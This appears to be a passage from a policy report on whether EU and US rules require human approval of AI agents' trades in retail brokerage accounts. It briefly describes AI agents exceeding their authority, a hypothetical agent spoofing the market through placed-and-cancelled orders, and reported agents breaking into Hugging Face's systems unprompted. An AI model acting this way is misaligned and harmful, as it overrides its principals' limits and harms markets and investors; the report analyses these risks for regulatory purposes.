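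Most retail customers' agents probably don't have direct electronic access (DEA). ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2017) quotes a further EU regulation under which a person has it only if they can exercise discretion over "the exact fraction of a second of order entry" and the order's lifetime within that timeframe. An agent doesn't seem to have that discretion if it sends its order to a broker's server, which checks the order and then decides where to send it. The law firm Reed Smith's guide *What is DEA?* (2016) also excludes online brokerage in which a member of the trading venue stands between the client and the market.

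The duties also suggest that their drafters had professional clients in mind. Before it grants direct electronic access, a broker has to examine the client's governance and ownership structure, trading controls and procedures for handling errors. These checks make little sense for an individual trading on a phone. If the client uses third-party software to reach the venue, RTS 6 requires the broker to ensure that the software contains equivalent pre-trade controls. For a customer's agent, the broker might have to ensure that a general-purpose AI application contains those controls.

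But ESMA has already issued guidance that appeared to widen the definition of direct electronic access, according to *Esma turns the screw on direct electronic access*, a trade press article. Brokers and exchanges had read the fraction-of-a-second test in different ways, and the exchange operator Deutsche Börse had concluded that end-users of its futures exchange, Eurex, did not have such access. ESMA could widen the definition again for brokers that let customers' agents send orders at high speed.

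Even without direct electronic access, a broker may have some duties over an agent's orders because its own software trades by algorithm. ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022) confirms that algorithmic trading includes functions that manage an order automatically and order routers that determine more than the venue. A broker that uses such software must monitor all algorithmic trading under its trading code, including its clients'. Scalable Capital says it doesn't review or monitor customers' agents, but that doesn't necessarily conflict with this duty, since a broker can monitor orders without examining the software that produced them.

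The question affects which protections a customer can count on. ESMA expects even firms that do no algorithmic trading to prevent erroneous orders, for example with maximum order values and checks that the client has enough cash. A broker should therefore catch an order for 20,000 shares that the customer can't pay for, whichever reading is right. It is less certain that the broker must also limit how many times a customer's agent repeats a strategy, or alert someone within five seconds if the agent begins to trade erratically, though national authorities that follow ESMA's briefing could well require both from the firm that executes the orders.

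### Why the AI Act does not require approval

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently among the uses it treats as high-risk. That duty therefore does not require brokers to put a person between an AI agent and the market. ESMA explains that the Act prohibits some systems outright, imposes strict obligations on high-risk ones, requires transparency from limited-risk ones and does not regulate the rest.

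An agent that deals directly with people may fall under the transparency rules, which ensure people are informed when necessary. A trading system that never interacts with the public would probably be exempt from even those. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year, so trading could still be added. The question would then be whether human oversight meant approving each order or only being able to watch the system and stop it.

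### Whether the trade suits the customer

RTS 6 protects the market and the firm, but it does much less for a customer whose agent buys something unsuitable at a fair price. Other parts of MiFID II deal with that problem, but only for some services. FESE (2021), the federation of European securities exchanges, notes in a response to ESMA that Articles 24 and 25 contain firms' duties on investment advice, including assessments of suitability and appropriateness. Suitability is about whether an investment fits the client's finances and goals, while appropriateness is about whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the product.

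Article 4 defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about one or more transactions, and portfolio management as running a client's portfolio at the firm's discretion under a mandate. If a broker's own agent did either, the broker would have to consider whether the trades suited the client. The customer from the previous section needs the money in the account for a house deposit in March. A suitability assessment should reveal this, and the firm's agent should not recommend shares in a biotechnology company that is awaiting a trial result.

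If the customer's own agent chooses the same shares, the broker hasn't recommended them and isn't managing the customer's investments. The broker may have to consider whether the customer understands what they are buying, but not what the money is for. The pre-trade controls wouldn't stop the order either, so the customer would have to notice the mistake when asked to approve the order or after the trade.

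## What US rules require of brokers and advisers

The customer with the house deposit would be in much the same position under US law. Brokers must check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange and must supervise their own business, but neither duty requires a person to accept each order. Whether a firm has to ask what the money is for depends on whether it gives advice. The SEC, a federal agency, writes the main rules for brokers and investment advisers. FINRA, which most brokers that deal with the public must join, adds its own rules and inspects its members.

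### The Market Access Rule

Some brokers used to let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifier without first checking the orders, a practice traders called naked access. The SEC ended this in November 2010 by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*. The rule came almost two years before faulty software ruined the trading firm Knight Capital, so it wasn't a response to that failure, though some accounts suggest it was.

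The rule covers brokers that can trade on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches buyers with sellers), and brokers that give customers that access. It applies equally whether a person, a conventional program or an AI agent wrote the order, so US brokers don't have to decide whether an agent's trading counts as algorithmic to know which checks to run.

Brokers may have to settle who runs the checks. If a customer's broker passes the order to another firm, which sends it to the exchange, the second firm is the one with market access. If a market maker fills the order from its own inventory, as happens with many US retail orders, the order never reaches an exchange or an alternative trading system. As worded in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the rule doesn't clearly cover that trade. Brokers still have good reason to run the same checks on every order,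 since they usually choose where to send an order only after accepting it.

Under paragraph (b), the broker needs controls and supervision that are "reasonably designed" for the risks that market access creates, including financial and regulatory ones, and it must describe them in writing. Paragraph (c) lists what the controls must do.

The broker must set credit or capital thresholds in advance, both for each customer and for itself, and reject any order that would exceed them. Where appropriate, it sets narrower limits for a sector or a single security. If a customer has $5,000 in cash and the agent orders $980,000 of Acme, this control stops the order. But if the agent buys $100 of Acme on each of 50 dips, the total never exceeds the customer's cash, even though the whole account ends up in one falling stock.

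The broker must also reject orders that exceed appropriate price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Duplicates are a realistic problem with agents. Suppose the broker accepts an order for 20 Acme shares, but the connection drops before the agent receives the result. The agent tries again, and the customer owns 40 shares. A check for duplicates could catch the second order, but it could also block a legitimate one, because an agent told to buy 20 shares at every dip will send identical orders. The broker could distinguish retries from new orders by requiring a separate reference number for each intended purchase, which the agent would reuse when retrying.

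The rule has no exact equivalent of the EU's repeated execution throttle, which switches a strategy off after a preset number of trades. The US check looks at orders "over a short period of time", so it would catch an agent that buys 50 times in a minute but would probably miss one that buys once a day for ten weeks.

Paragraph (c) also requires regulatory controls. The broker must block orders in securities that the customer may not trade and orders that don't meet the legal requirements that apply before entry. Its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of executed trades. It must also limit access to its trading systems to "persons and accounts" that it has approved and authorised. A broker that opens a dedicated account for an agent has clearly authorised the customer and the account, but it may know nothing about the AI application that the customer connects. The rule predates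 such software and doesn't specify whether the broker must approve the application too.

All these controls mainly protect the broker and the market. FINRA's *Market Access* quotes the rule's purpose, which is to prevent brokers from jeopardising their own financial condition, other market participants, the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system. A retail customer can lose $5,000 of their own money on Acme without endangering any of these.

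### Who controls the limits

Paragraph (d) requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial and regulatory controls. A spending limit that a customer sets in an AI application doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a confirmation button that the application's developer can change or remove. The broker can offer both, but it also needs its own checks.

The paragraph has one exception, which lets a broker hand specific regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker. The customer must know more than the broker does about the person who ultimately placed the order, and the broker must first review the arrangement thoroughly and put it in a written contract. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff added in 2014 that the customer must not be trading for its own account. The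 exception doesn't cover credit thresholds or checks for erroneous orders, and the broker that grants access remains responsible overall.

An AI company that isn't a registered broker therefore can't take over any of these controls, and a retail customer can't waive them. This limits the view that the customer should decide, because the broker must still run its checks even when the customer lets an agent trade without approval.

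Paragraph (e) requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and fix problems promptly. The chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of the financial controls as the basis for this certificate. The chief executive would need to know that the controls still work when customers' agents send the orders, but doesn't have to vouch for the agents themselves. Tests designed around people who enter a few orders a week might not show whether the controls work for agents.

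Under paragraph (f), the SEC can exempt a broker, with or without conditions, if it considers this necessary or appropriate in the public interest and consistent with protecting investors. It could use this power to let a firm try different controls for agents.

### FINRA's rules on supervision

FINRA Rule 3110 requires a broker to supervise its staff and business. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, summarises this as a requirement to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to the firm's business. FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, so the requirement also applies when the firm uses an AI agent.

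One part of Rule 3110 requires a registered principal, a supervisor who has qualified with FINRA, to review the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing. The principal can do this after the trade, so this part of the rule requires review afterwards rather than per-trade approval. FINRA also lets firms concentrate on the riskiest transactions instead of examining each one in detail.

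FINRA's Regulatory Notice 15-09, published in March 2015, suggests practices for supervising trading algorithms. They cover risk assessment, software development, testing, trading systems and compliance. For example, a firm can record every code change, describe each strategy in plain language so that compliance staff needn't read the code, and make sure it can quickly disable an algorithm that misbehaves. These practices are guidance on how to meet the general US duty to supervise, whereas the EU's RTS 6 makes several similar practices detailed legal requirements.

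The advice about recording changes is harder to follow with a language model. A broker can record exactly what a programmer changed, such as lowering the threshold for a dip from 98% to 97% of the previous close. But if an AI company updates the model that the broker rents, the agent's trades may change even though the broker's code hasn't. FINRA now suggests that firms track which model version they used and when, and consider storing the prompts and outputs.

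Under a further notice, 16-21, employees and other associated persons of a broker must register with FINRA if they design, develop or significantly modify an algorithmic trading strategy. An employee who writes the standing instructions for a broker's own agent has arguably designed a strategy, even without writing any code. The requirement doesn't apply to the engineers who trained the underlying model at an AI company, because they aren't associated with the broker. It also doesn't apply to a customer who gives an agent an instruction such as "buy the dips".

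### What FINRA has published about AI agents

FINRA released its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025, according to Goodwin's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI And Cyber Risk Management And Governance* (2026). The risks it lists include agents that act without human approval, agents that exceed the authority a user meant to give them, chains of reasoning that are hard to trace, and general-purpose agents that lack industry knowledge. It also lists badly designed reward functions (the scoring rules used in training), which could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors.

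FINRA then says that brokers "may wish to consider" how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a "human in the loop", how to track what the agent does, and how to restrict its actions. None of this requires a person to approve each trade. By asking where a person should be involved, FINRA seems to accept that some steps will happen without one. A firm could, for example, have someone approve orders above $10,000 or each new strategy.

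Goodwin, a law firm, reads the report as stressing continued human involvement throughout. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) emphasizes that financial institutions remain responsible for what their agents do, even without requirements written for the technology. According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, advises firms to keep people in the loop where appropriate and to have employees who can answer for AI processes. He also says that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI".

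Guidance can still have legal effects. If a brokerage firm let its own agent trade large sums with no approval, tight limits or monitoring, FINRA could find that the firm's supervisory system was not reasonably designed, and could cite its earlier warning about this risk. A firm might therefore need human approval if it has no other adequate controls. A firm with strict limits and good monitoring would have a much better argument for not requiring approval.

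FINRA's observations mostly concern agents that brokers use. Ruppert lists "trade execution agents" among the types that member firms are beginning to explore, and says they operate with varying levels of human oversight. A customer's agent differs because the broker didn't build it, doesn't instruct it and may not know which model it runs on.

### Executing, recommending and managing

In the earlier example, an agent puts $2,000 of a house deposit into a biotechnology company awaiting a trial result. A US firm's duty to prevent this depends on the firm's role in the decision.

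If the customer's own agent chose the shares, the broker only carries out the order. It must apply the relevant market access controls, seek best execution, keep records and watch for suspicious trading. It generally has no duty to judge the choices of a customer who directs their own account, so it will execute this order.

If the broker recommends the shares to a retail customer, Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020, applies. The broker must act in the customer's best interest and must not put its own interest first. It must disclose important facts about the relationship, deal with its conflicts of interest, and have policies for complying with the rule. It must also take reasonable care, which includes having a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation suits this customer's finances, goals, time horizon and need for cash. A customer who needs the money in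 March has a short time horizon, so the biotechnology shares would be very hard to justify.

The broker's duty normally ends with the recommendation. The broker doesn't have to monitor the investment afterward unless it has agreed to, and the customer can ignore the advice. The customer therefore already gives a form of approval for each recommended trade, but this is because the customer controls the account, not because AI is considered unreliable.

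An investment adviser that manages a client's money owes more than a broker does, because the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes the adviser a fiduciary. It must serve the client's interest with care and loyalty throughout the relationship. It has to understand the client's objectives and monitor the portfolio as often as the agreed service requires. An adviser that uses an AI agent to pick investments remains responsible for whether they suit the client.

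A fiduciary duty doesn't require approval of every trade either. Many clients give an adviser discretion because they don't want to approve trades, while others keep the final decision. But an adviser can't treat a client's consent to discretion as consent to careless investing. If an adviser uses an AI agent, whether its own staff need to look at each trade to exercise proper care presumably depends on the size of the trades and the quality of the other controls.

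When a broker has discretion over a customer's account, FINRA Rule 3260 requires the firm to approve each discretionary order promptly in writing. The firm can do this after the order is entered, so the rule doesn't require a person to approve the order beforehand. A broker whose own AI agent traded with discretion would still have to work out how to comply. The rule concerns discretion that a customer gives to the firm or its staff, so it doesn't obviously cover an agent that the customer brings.

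In January, Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, said that advisers could use AI to help decide how to vote their clients' shares. But according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026), he also said that AI able to carry out its own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment. His remarks concerned votes at company meetings and aren't a rule, though they might still make an adviser hesitate to let an agent buy shares unsupervised.

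### Where the situations overlap

A broker that executes orders can end up recommending trades too. Whether a communication is a recommendation depends on the circumstances, including whether an investor could reasonably see it as a call to act on a particular security. Suppose a broker's server answers an agent's request for prices and adds that customers with similar accounts are buying Acme. If a person read that on a screen, it might well count as a recommendation. It is unsettled whether the same words count when they are sent to software acting for the customer, though it would be odd if the broker could avoid the duty that comes with a recommendation that way.

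A plain list of the day's biggest movers is less likely to be a recommendation in the legal sense. But such a list swayed the crypto-trading agents that Barton and colleagues studied, so a broker might influence a trade considerably without recommending anything.

It is also unclear whether the Advisers Act covers the AI company. The Act generally covers anyone in the business of giving advice about securities for pay, with exceptions that include publishers of impersonal advice. A newspaper column about biotechnology shares is impersonal, but a paid chatbot that picks a stock to fit the customer's holdings probably is not. The company could argue that it sells a general tool and that the customer decided to use it for investing. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) notes that Daly acknowledged open questions about whether AI tools give investment advice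 or require registration.

In May, SEC Chair Paul Atkins stated the agency's general principle in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*: firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, and the SEC will not dictate which models they use. Commissioner Hester Peirce took a similar position on firms' responsibility for their AI agents in March, according to Mondaq's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry* (2026). Under this principle, a broker that offers its own agent is responsible for the outcomes. The principle gives much less guidance when the broker supplies the account, an AI company supplies the model and the customer connects the two. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, on the blog elmerdata.ai (2026), raises the question of who deployed the tool in that case.

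### Manipulation when a model chose the orders

Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act prohibits a series of trades that moves a security's price or creates active trading, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Section 10(b), the broader ban on fraud and manipulation, requires scienter, which the Supreme Court defined in 1976 as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Federal appeals courts have generally accepted extreme recklessness as well.

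The agent from the previous section places large sell orders and then cancels them so that it can buy Acme cheaply. If the customer told the agent to do this, the instruction shows the customer's intent. If the customer asked only for a good price but later noticed the pattern and let the agent continue, a court might find recklessness. If the customer never noticed, it is hard to identify anyone who intended to deceive the market, because the broker didn't choose the orders and the AI company didn't know about them.

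Older algorithms caused fewer such difficulties because somebody had to design the scheme. In 2015 a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them before they execute. The programmer he had hired testified about what Coscia wanted the software to do. If an agent works out the same tactic by itself, there is no programmer who can give that testimony.

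An AI agent may leave a log in which the model describes its plan. The description doesn't prove a person's intent and, like any reason a model gives, may be inaccurate. But a trader who read "sell orders will lower the price" in the log and kept the agent running would find it hard to claim ignorance. This gives an unscrupulous customer a reason not to read the log, although courts can treat deliberate ignorance as evidence against a person.

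A person who approves each trade wouldn't necessarily have the missing intent, because the pattern isn't visible in any single order. If the approval screen showed the whole sequence, including the planned cancellations, that person would be much more exposed to liability.

In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, the securities lawyer Joseph Hall asks what could replace scienter if no person is behind a financial crime. He wrote it after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human telling them to. One option is to hold whoever runs an agent liable for its manipulation, regardless of their intent. That would give them a strong reason to monitor the agent, and nobody could avoid responsibility by leaving the tactics to software.

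But intent also helps determine whether conduct is manipulation, not just who deserves blame. Market makers cancel most of their orders for legitimate reasons, mainly because prices have moved, and the purpose behind an order often distinguishes an honest cancellation from spoofing. Without an intent test, regulators would have to define manipulation by its effects or by patterns of trading, and could punish useful activity. The EU partly takes this approach. Its Market Abuse Regulation generally doesn't require proof of intent, and treats trades and orders as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals, with a defence for legitimate reasons.

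For now, US regulators could pursue the broker for poor supervision instead. FINRA expects brokers with market access to review trading for potentially manipulative patterns, and a regulator can show that a broker's surveillance was inadequate without proving that the broker intended manipulation. This approach works best when the broker's systems should have found the pattern. Regulators can't use it against a customer or an AI company, because neither has a broker's duty to supervise.

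### The withdrawn proposal and the letter from Congress

In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive technology when they deal with investors. A firm would have had to find conflicts of interest in which the technology put the firm ahead of its customers, and eliminate them or neutralise their effect. The proposal addressed cases such as an app that used a model to prompt customers to trade more often because the broker earned money from each trade. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with several others.

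The rule would not have required approval of each trade. It would probably have left much of today's problem unaddressed, because it covered technology that the firm uses and not an agent that the customer connects. It might have applied to a broker's own agent, or to a model that decides what the broker shows customers.

On 23 June 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to Atkins about agents in retail brokerage accounts. Six other members of the House Financial Services Committee also signed the letter (Rep. Bill Foster's office, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). In it, Foster and Sherman (2026) encourage the SEC to revisit the issues in the 2023 proposal and ask it to answer 13 questions by 31 July.

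The members ask whether the SEC consulted brokers and AI companies before the launches, and whether it gave any of them formal approval, an exemption or guidance. They also ask whether it has required or recommended safeguards such as trade approval procedures, transaction logs, procedures for customer disputes, restrictions on the model's access to data, and limits on funding, positions and order size. They don't argue that every trade needs approval.

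The most important question for brokers is whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest. For AI companies, the members ask when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, whether it would have to act in the user's best interest, and what liability it bears. They also ask about agents that act on invented or manipulated information, and about agents that make similar trades at the same time. Their last question is whether the SEC has enough authority or needs new legislation.

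By 13 August, the blog elmerdata.ai had found no public response to the letter. According to the blog, this isn't very surprising because the letter is a request, not a subpoena, all the signatories belong to the minority party, and agencies sometimes answer such letters privately. In July, *Statement by Chair Atkins on the 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (Atkins, 2026) set out plans for crypto assets, public companies and private markets, but did not mention a rule on trading agents.

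Since then the SEC has relied on existing duties and inspections. On 19 October the director of its Investment Management Division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands". He warned that guidance might come too late and cover too little (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). Four days later the SEC (2026) published its examination priorities for fiscal year 2027. They include brokers' trading practices and supervision, and "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order.

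SEC examiners will check, among other things, whether algorithms produce advice that fits investors' profiles or stated strategies, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). Such checks could catch an adviser's agent that buys biotechnology shares with a client's house deposit. WilmerHale's *SEC 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) adds that examiners are trying harder to understand how generative AI affects firms' core business and whether firms still meet their technology-neutral obligations. Inspections of firms' own AI may do little to settle who is responsible for an agent that a customer brings.

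### EU and US duties side by side

| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each order | No general requirement | No general requirement |
| Checks before the market | Five types of control, including a throttle on repeated strategies | Credit or capital thresholds; rejection of erroneous and duplicate orders |
| Control over the limits | The investment firm | The broker, with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers |
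| Monitoring | Real-time alerts within five seconds | Immediate reports of executed trades to surveillance staff |
| Stopping an algorithm | Mandatory kill function | FINRA guidance suggests being able to disable it quickly |
| Yearly review | Validation report, approved by senior management | Review of controls, certified by the chief executive |
| Orders from a customer's own agent | Unclear whether RTS 6 applies | Market Access Rule covers orders sent to an exchange or alternative trading system; the SEC has not settled what else the broker owes |
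| Fit with the customer's needs | Suitability duty for advice and portfolio management | Regulation Best Interest for brokers' recommendations; fiduciary duty for advisers |
| Intent in manipulation cases | Generally not required | Generally required, though recklessness can be enough under section 10(b) |

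## The case for letting customers switch approval off

Neither EU nor US law generally requires a person to accept each order, so a broker can leave that choice to the customer. Supporters argue that the money belongs to the customer. An adult may already put a whole brokerage account into one small company, or hire a manager who trades it without asking. If customers may make bad trades with their own money, it's hard to explain why they may not let software trade for them. Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, made the commercial version of this argument in May, when Robinhood (2026) opened its accounts to outside agents and he extended the firm's mission to "democratize finance for all" to include agents.

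Requiring constant approval also defeats much of the purpose of an agent, which is most useful while the customer is at work or asleep. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which lets an agent carry out a standing instruction repeatedly, and one of the company's examples is a strategy that runs overnight. If the agent needed approval first, a trade it found at 3 a.m. would have to wait until the customer woke up.

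Some customers want an agent because they don't trust their own judgment when they have to decide. Angel Gutierrez, a full-time options trader in a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, built one that scores his contracts to determine when to sell. He says he no longer wonders in the moment whether he is being too greedy. If he had to approve each trade, he would face that question again every time. Per-trade approval assumes that the customer's judgment is better than the agent's, but Gutierrez built his agent because he believes its judgment is better than his. Ordinary stop and limit orders would give him some of the same discipline, but they act on price alone.

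Supporters add that a broker can cap a customer's losses instead of screening the agent's trades. A customer who puts $500 in a separate account for the agent has decided in advance how much to risk.

This argument applies only to losses that fall on the customer. If thousands of agents sold the same stock at once, other investors would bear some of the losses without having agreed to the risk.

### What the brokers offer

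At Robinhood's May launch, customers had to bring their own agent. The firm said agents would preview orders with the customer "when appropriate", so some orders could go through without a preview. Robinhood also launched a credit card for agents that day, and customers could opt in to approving every purchase on it.

Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app on 29 September. The customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account and picks a model. The Fortune article *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. Approval of each trade is on by default. The setting appears during setup, and the customer can change it at any time.

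When approval is on by default, customers who never look at the settings keep the safeguard, and those who want the agent to trade on its own have to turn it off. Doing so shows that they agreed to trades without approval, but it is much weaker evidence that they understood what the agent might do with an instruction like "buy the dips".

Moomoo launched agent trading in April, and Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among the firms that let customers connect their own agents. Finder, a site that compares financial products, read the public disclosures of five firms. The table gives its findings for all of them except Robinhood.

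| Product | Safeguards | What the terms leave to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Public (Agents) | The customer approves each agent before it goes live; all actions stay within one brokerage environment | Judging whether a strategy is suitable and checking the instructions before activation |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate sub-account; the customer limits the capital, the permitted assets and the size of trades | Full responsibility for trading; outputs are "not investment advice" |
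| Coinbase Advisor | Registered investment adviser; the customer approves every action | Full responsibility for trading |
| SoFi (Composer) | The customer sets the trading rules and can test them on past prices | The final decision on every trade |
| Webull (MCP server) | Connects to the customer's main account; the disclosures describe no separate sub-account | Checking orders and monitoring positions |

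Public's customers approve the agent and its instructions once, but that approval means little if the instructions are as vague as "find promising technology stocks". SoFi's product is closer to older rule-based algorithms, because the customer writes the rules before any trading starts.

Webull's arrangement fits the argument for customer choice least well, because an agent that trades in the main account puts all the money there at risk unless the customer sets another limit.

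### How many customers use agents

The available numbers come from the companies themselves. Robinhood said on 29 September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents since May, about 0.5% of its roughly 29 million customers. Tenev said on the 27 October earnings call that these accounts held more than $250 million and that use and trading were accelerating, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. The firm's customers hold almost $400 billion, so agents have access to about 0.06% of that.

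Robinhood also reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes these as transactions, but the tools include price quotes and balance checks as well as orders. The average is about 200 uses a day for each of the 150,000 accounts. An agent that checks a few prices every ten minutes could reach that without buying anything.

Moomoo's US chief forecasts that agents will account for about 20% of trading volume by the end of the year. An agent can trade far more often than a person, so a small share of customers could generate that 20%.

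These figures show that some customers want agents, but not how many want to stop approving trades, because the figures don't separate agents that ask for approval from agents that don't.

### What a separate account caps

Robinhood's $250 million across 150,000 accounts averages about $1,700 per account, or less if customers opened more accounts in October. A few accounts may be large and many nearly empty. Still, the average suggests that most customers are experimenting with modest sums, as supporters of customer choice would hope.

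A customer can lose no more than the account's balance, but that can be much larger than the original deposit. Finder describes Lobstar Wilde, a crypto-trading bot that an OpenAI employee built in February and funded with $50,000. Within three days, it tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent its entire holdings, which the bot said were worth about $250,000. The bot wasn't connected to a brokerage, but a brokerage customer whose agent does well faces the same problem, because the amount at risk grows with each gain unless the customer withdraws some of the money.

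The cap also depends on what the agent may buy. Robinhood's help page *Trading with your agent* described agents that could only buy shares and sell the ones they held, so they couldn't lose more than the account contained. The firm has since been adding other types of asset, and its product page warns that certain complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. Borrowing to invest can do the same. If an agent puts $1,700 of the customer's money and $1,700 of borrowed money into shares that then fall by 60%, the customer loses the whole $1,700 and still owes $340.

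An outside agent can also read the customer's other Robinhood accounts, so the balance in any one account doesn't limit what the agent can learn. Robinhood warns that once customers share this data with an AI company, the data leaves Robinhood's security environment and the AI company's terms apply.

Above all, a separate account helps only if the customer can spare the money in it. Finder, which earns money from some of the firms it features, calls Robinhood's accounts for agents "powerful, but best kept to money you can afford to lose". The customer with a house deposit would risk only $500 if they gave the agent that much and left the rest elsewhere. If they moved the whole deposit into the agent's account to earn a little more before March, they could lose all of it.

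### Who bears the loss

Robinhood states on its help page that the customer assumes "all risk" for trades that agents execute, and that it takes no responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions. According to Finder, all five firms it examined put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Coinbase Advisor does so even though it is a registered investment adviser and so owes its clients a fiduciary duty.

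If a customer disputes a trade, Robinhood's support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. Suppose the customer asked for 20 shares of Acme and the agent bought 400. The record would make the mistake easy to prove, but Robinhood's published terms don't promise compensation.

According to Roberts, Robinhood believes that hosting agents isn't financial advice, and that a customer who follows an agent's suggestion is in much the same position as one who asks the internet or a friend. This argument is fairly persuasive when the customer brings an outside agent that Robinhood has never seen. It is weaker for the agents in Robinhood's own app, where the broker selects the models, connects them to its trading tools and offers paid data services to go with them. Yet the product page for these agents carries a disclosure that Robinhood does not "control, supervise,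 monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents.

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* addresses the in-app agent more directly, but it is a contract for employees who tested the agent before release, so the terms for customers may differ. It describes the agent as Robinhood's own product, powered by an outside company's model, but says the agent's output is not a recommendation from Robinhood. Testers had to judge for themselves whether an investment was suitable. They also accepted responsibility for any manipulative trading pattern the agent produced, even unintentionally on their part.

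Turning approval off has another cost. In the same contract, testers acknowledged that if the agent traded while they weren't looking at the app, they might miss quotes and disclosures, including some that the law requires brokers to display. An approval screen is one place where a broker gives customers this information. Without that screen, customers have to look for the information themselves, often after the trade.

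Terms like these divide losses between the broker and the customer, but they don't settle whether the broker has met its legal duties.

Customers may also expect the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) to help. SIPC is a US nonprofit that protects customers when a brokerage firm fails and their assets are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 for cash. If Robinhood went bankrupt and a customer's 20 Acme shares couldn't be found, SIPC would work to replace them.

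SIPC wouldn't compensate a customer for an agent's bad trade, because it doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or claims about bad advice. If the agent bought 400 shares that are now worth less than the customer paid, the account still holds all 400, so there are no missing shares to replace. Cryptocurrency held through Robinhood has no SIPC protection even if the firm fails.

### Whether agents beat the market

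Customers don't need to show that an agent is profitable before using it, just as they don't need to show that their own stock picks are. But people who switch off approval in the hope of higher returns should know how good the evidence for those returns is.

Some early users are pleased. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor and content creator, told the Journal that his account at Public grew from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months with an agent's help. One trade in two options contracts on the chip maker Micron returned more than 500%. Colin Edsman, who uses several Claude agents at Robinhood, says they are outperforming most of the accounts he runs himself.

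Luck alone would produce such stories. If each of 150,000 accounts had an even chance of beating the market in any quarter, almost 19,000 would beat it three quarters in a row without any skill. The owners of those accounts would have more reason than other owners to talk to journalists.

Benchmarks avoid this problem by choosing the models before anyone knows the results. *StockBench* (2025) gave language models $100,000 in simulated money to trade 20 large US stocks from the Dow Jones index. Each model received prices, company fundamentals and news every day and decided what to buy, sell or hold. The test used past prices from 82 trading days between March and June 2025, a period recent enough that the models shouldn't have seen it in training. Buying all the stocks and holding them returned about 0.4%, compared with about 2.5% for the best model and about 0.3% for GPT-5. *StockBench* concludes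 that most of the agents struggled to beat buying and holding, though several showed some promise in returns and in managing risk.

*AI-Trader* (2025) tested six models live over several weeks in late 2025, using simulated money at real market prices (paper trading). The models traded US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and had to search for relevant news themselves. Most earned poor returns and controlled risk badly. A model's general ability did not guarantee that it would trade well.

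A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper quoted in the Journal's report examined models' investment advice rather than their daily trading. When asked for a general investment strategy, the models recommended concentrated portfolios, stocks with high valuations and the companies that appear most often in the media. These choices did not appear to outperform passive benchmarks.

The models tested in *StockBench* and *AI-Trader* are now old, and the models Robinhood offers may trade better. There is little evidence on newer models' profits. The Elm Wealth experiment compared models with human players, many of whom may have done worse than an index fund, so it can't show that Claude would beat an index fund.

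### What a few months of trading can show

Even a good result over a few months is weak evidence of skill, because random differences between a portfolio and the market are large over such periods. Let α be the agent's true advantage over the market per year, σ the yearly volatility of the difference between their returns, and T the number of years of trading. The agent's expected lead is then αT, while luck typically moves the result by σ√T in either direction. For the expected lead to be twice as large as the typical effect of luck, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, the test has to last

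**T = (2σ/α)²**

Suppose σ is 10%, which is plausible for a portfolio of a few stocks. Over the four months of *StockBench*, luck would typically move a result by almost 6 percentage points. The best model's lead over buying and holding was about 2 points, so it could easily be chance. The best of several models will also look better than it is, because luck as well as skill affects the ranking.

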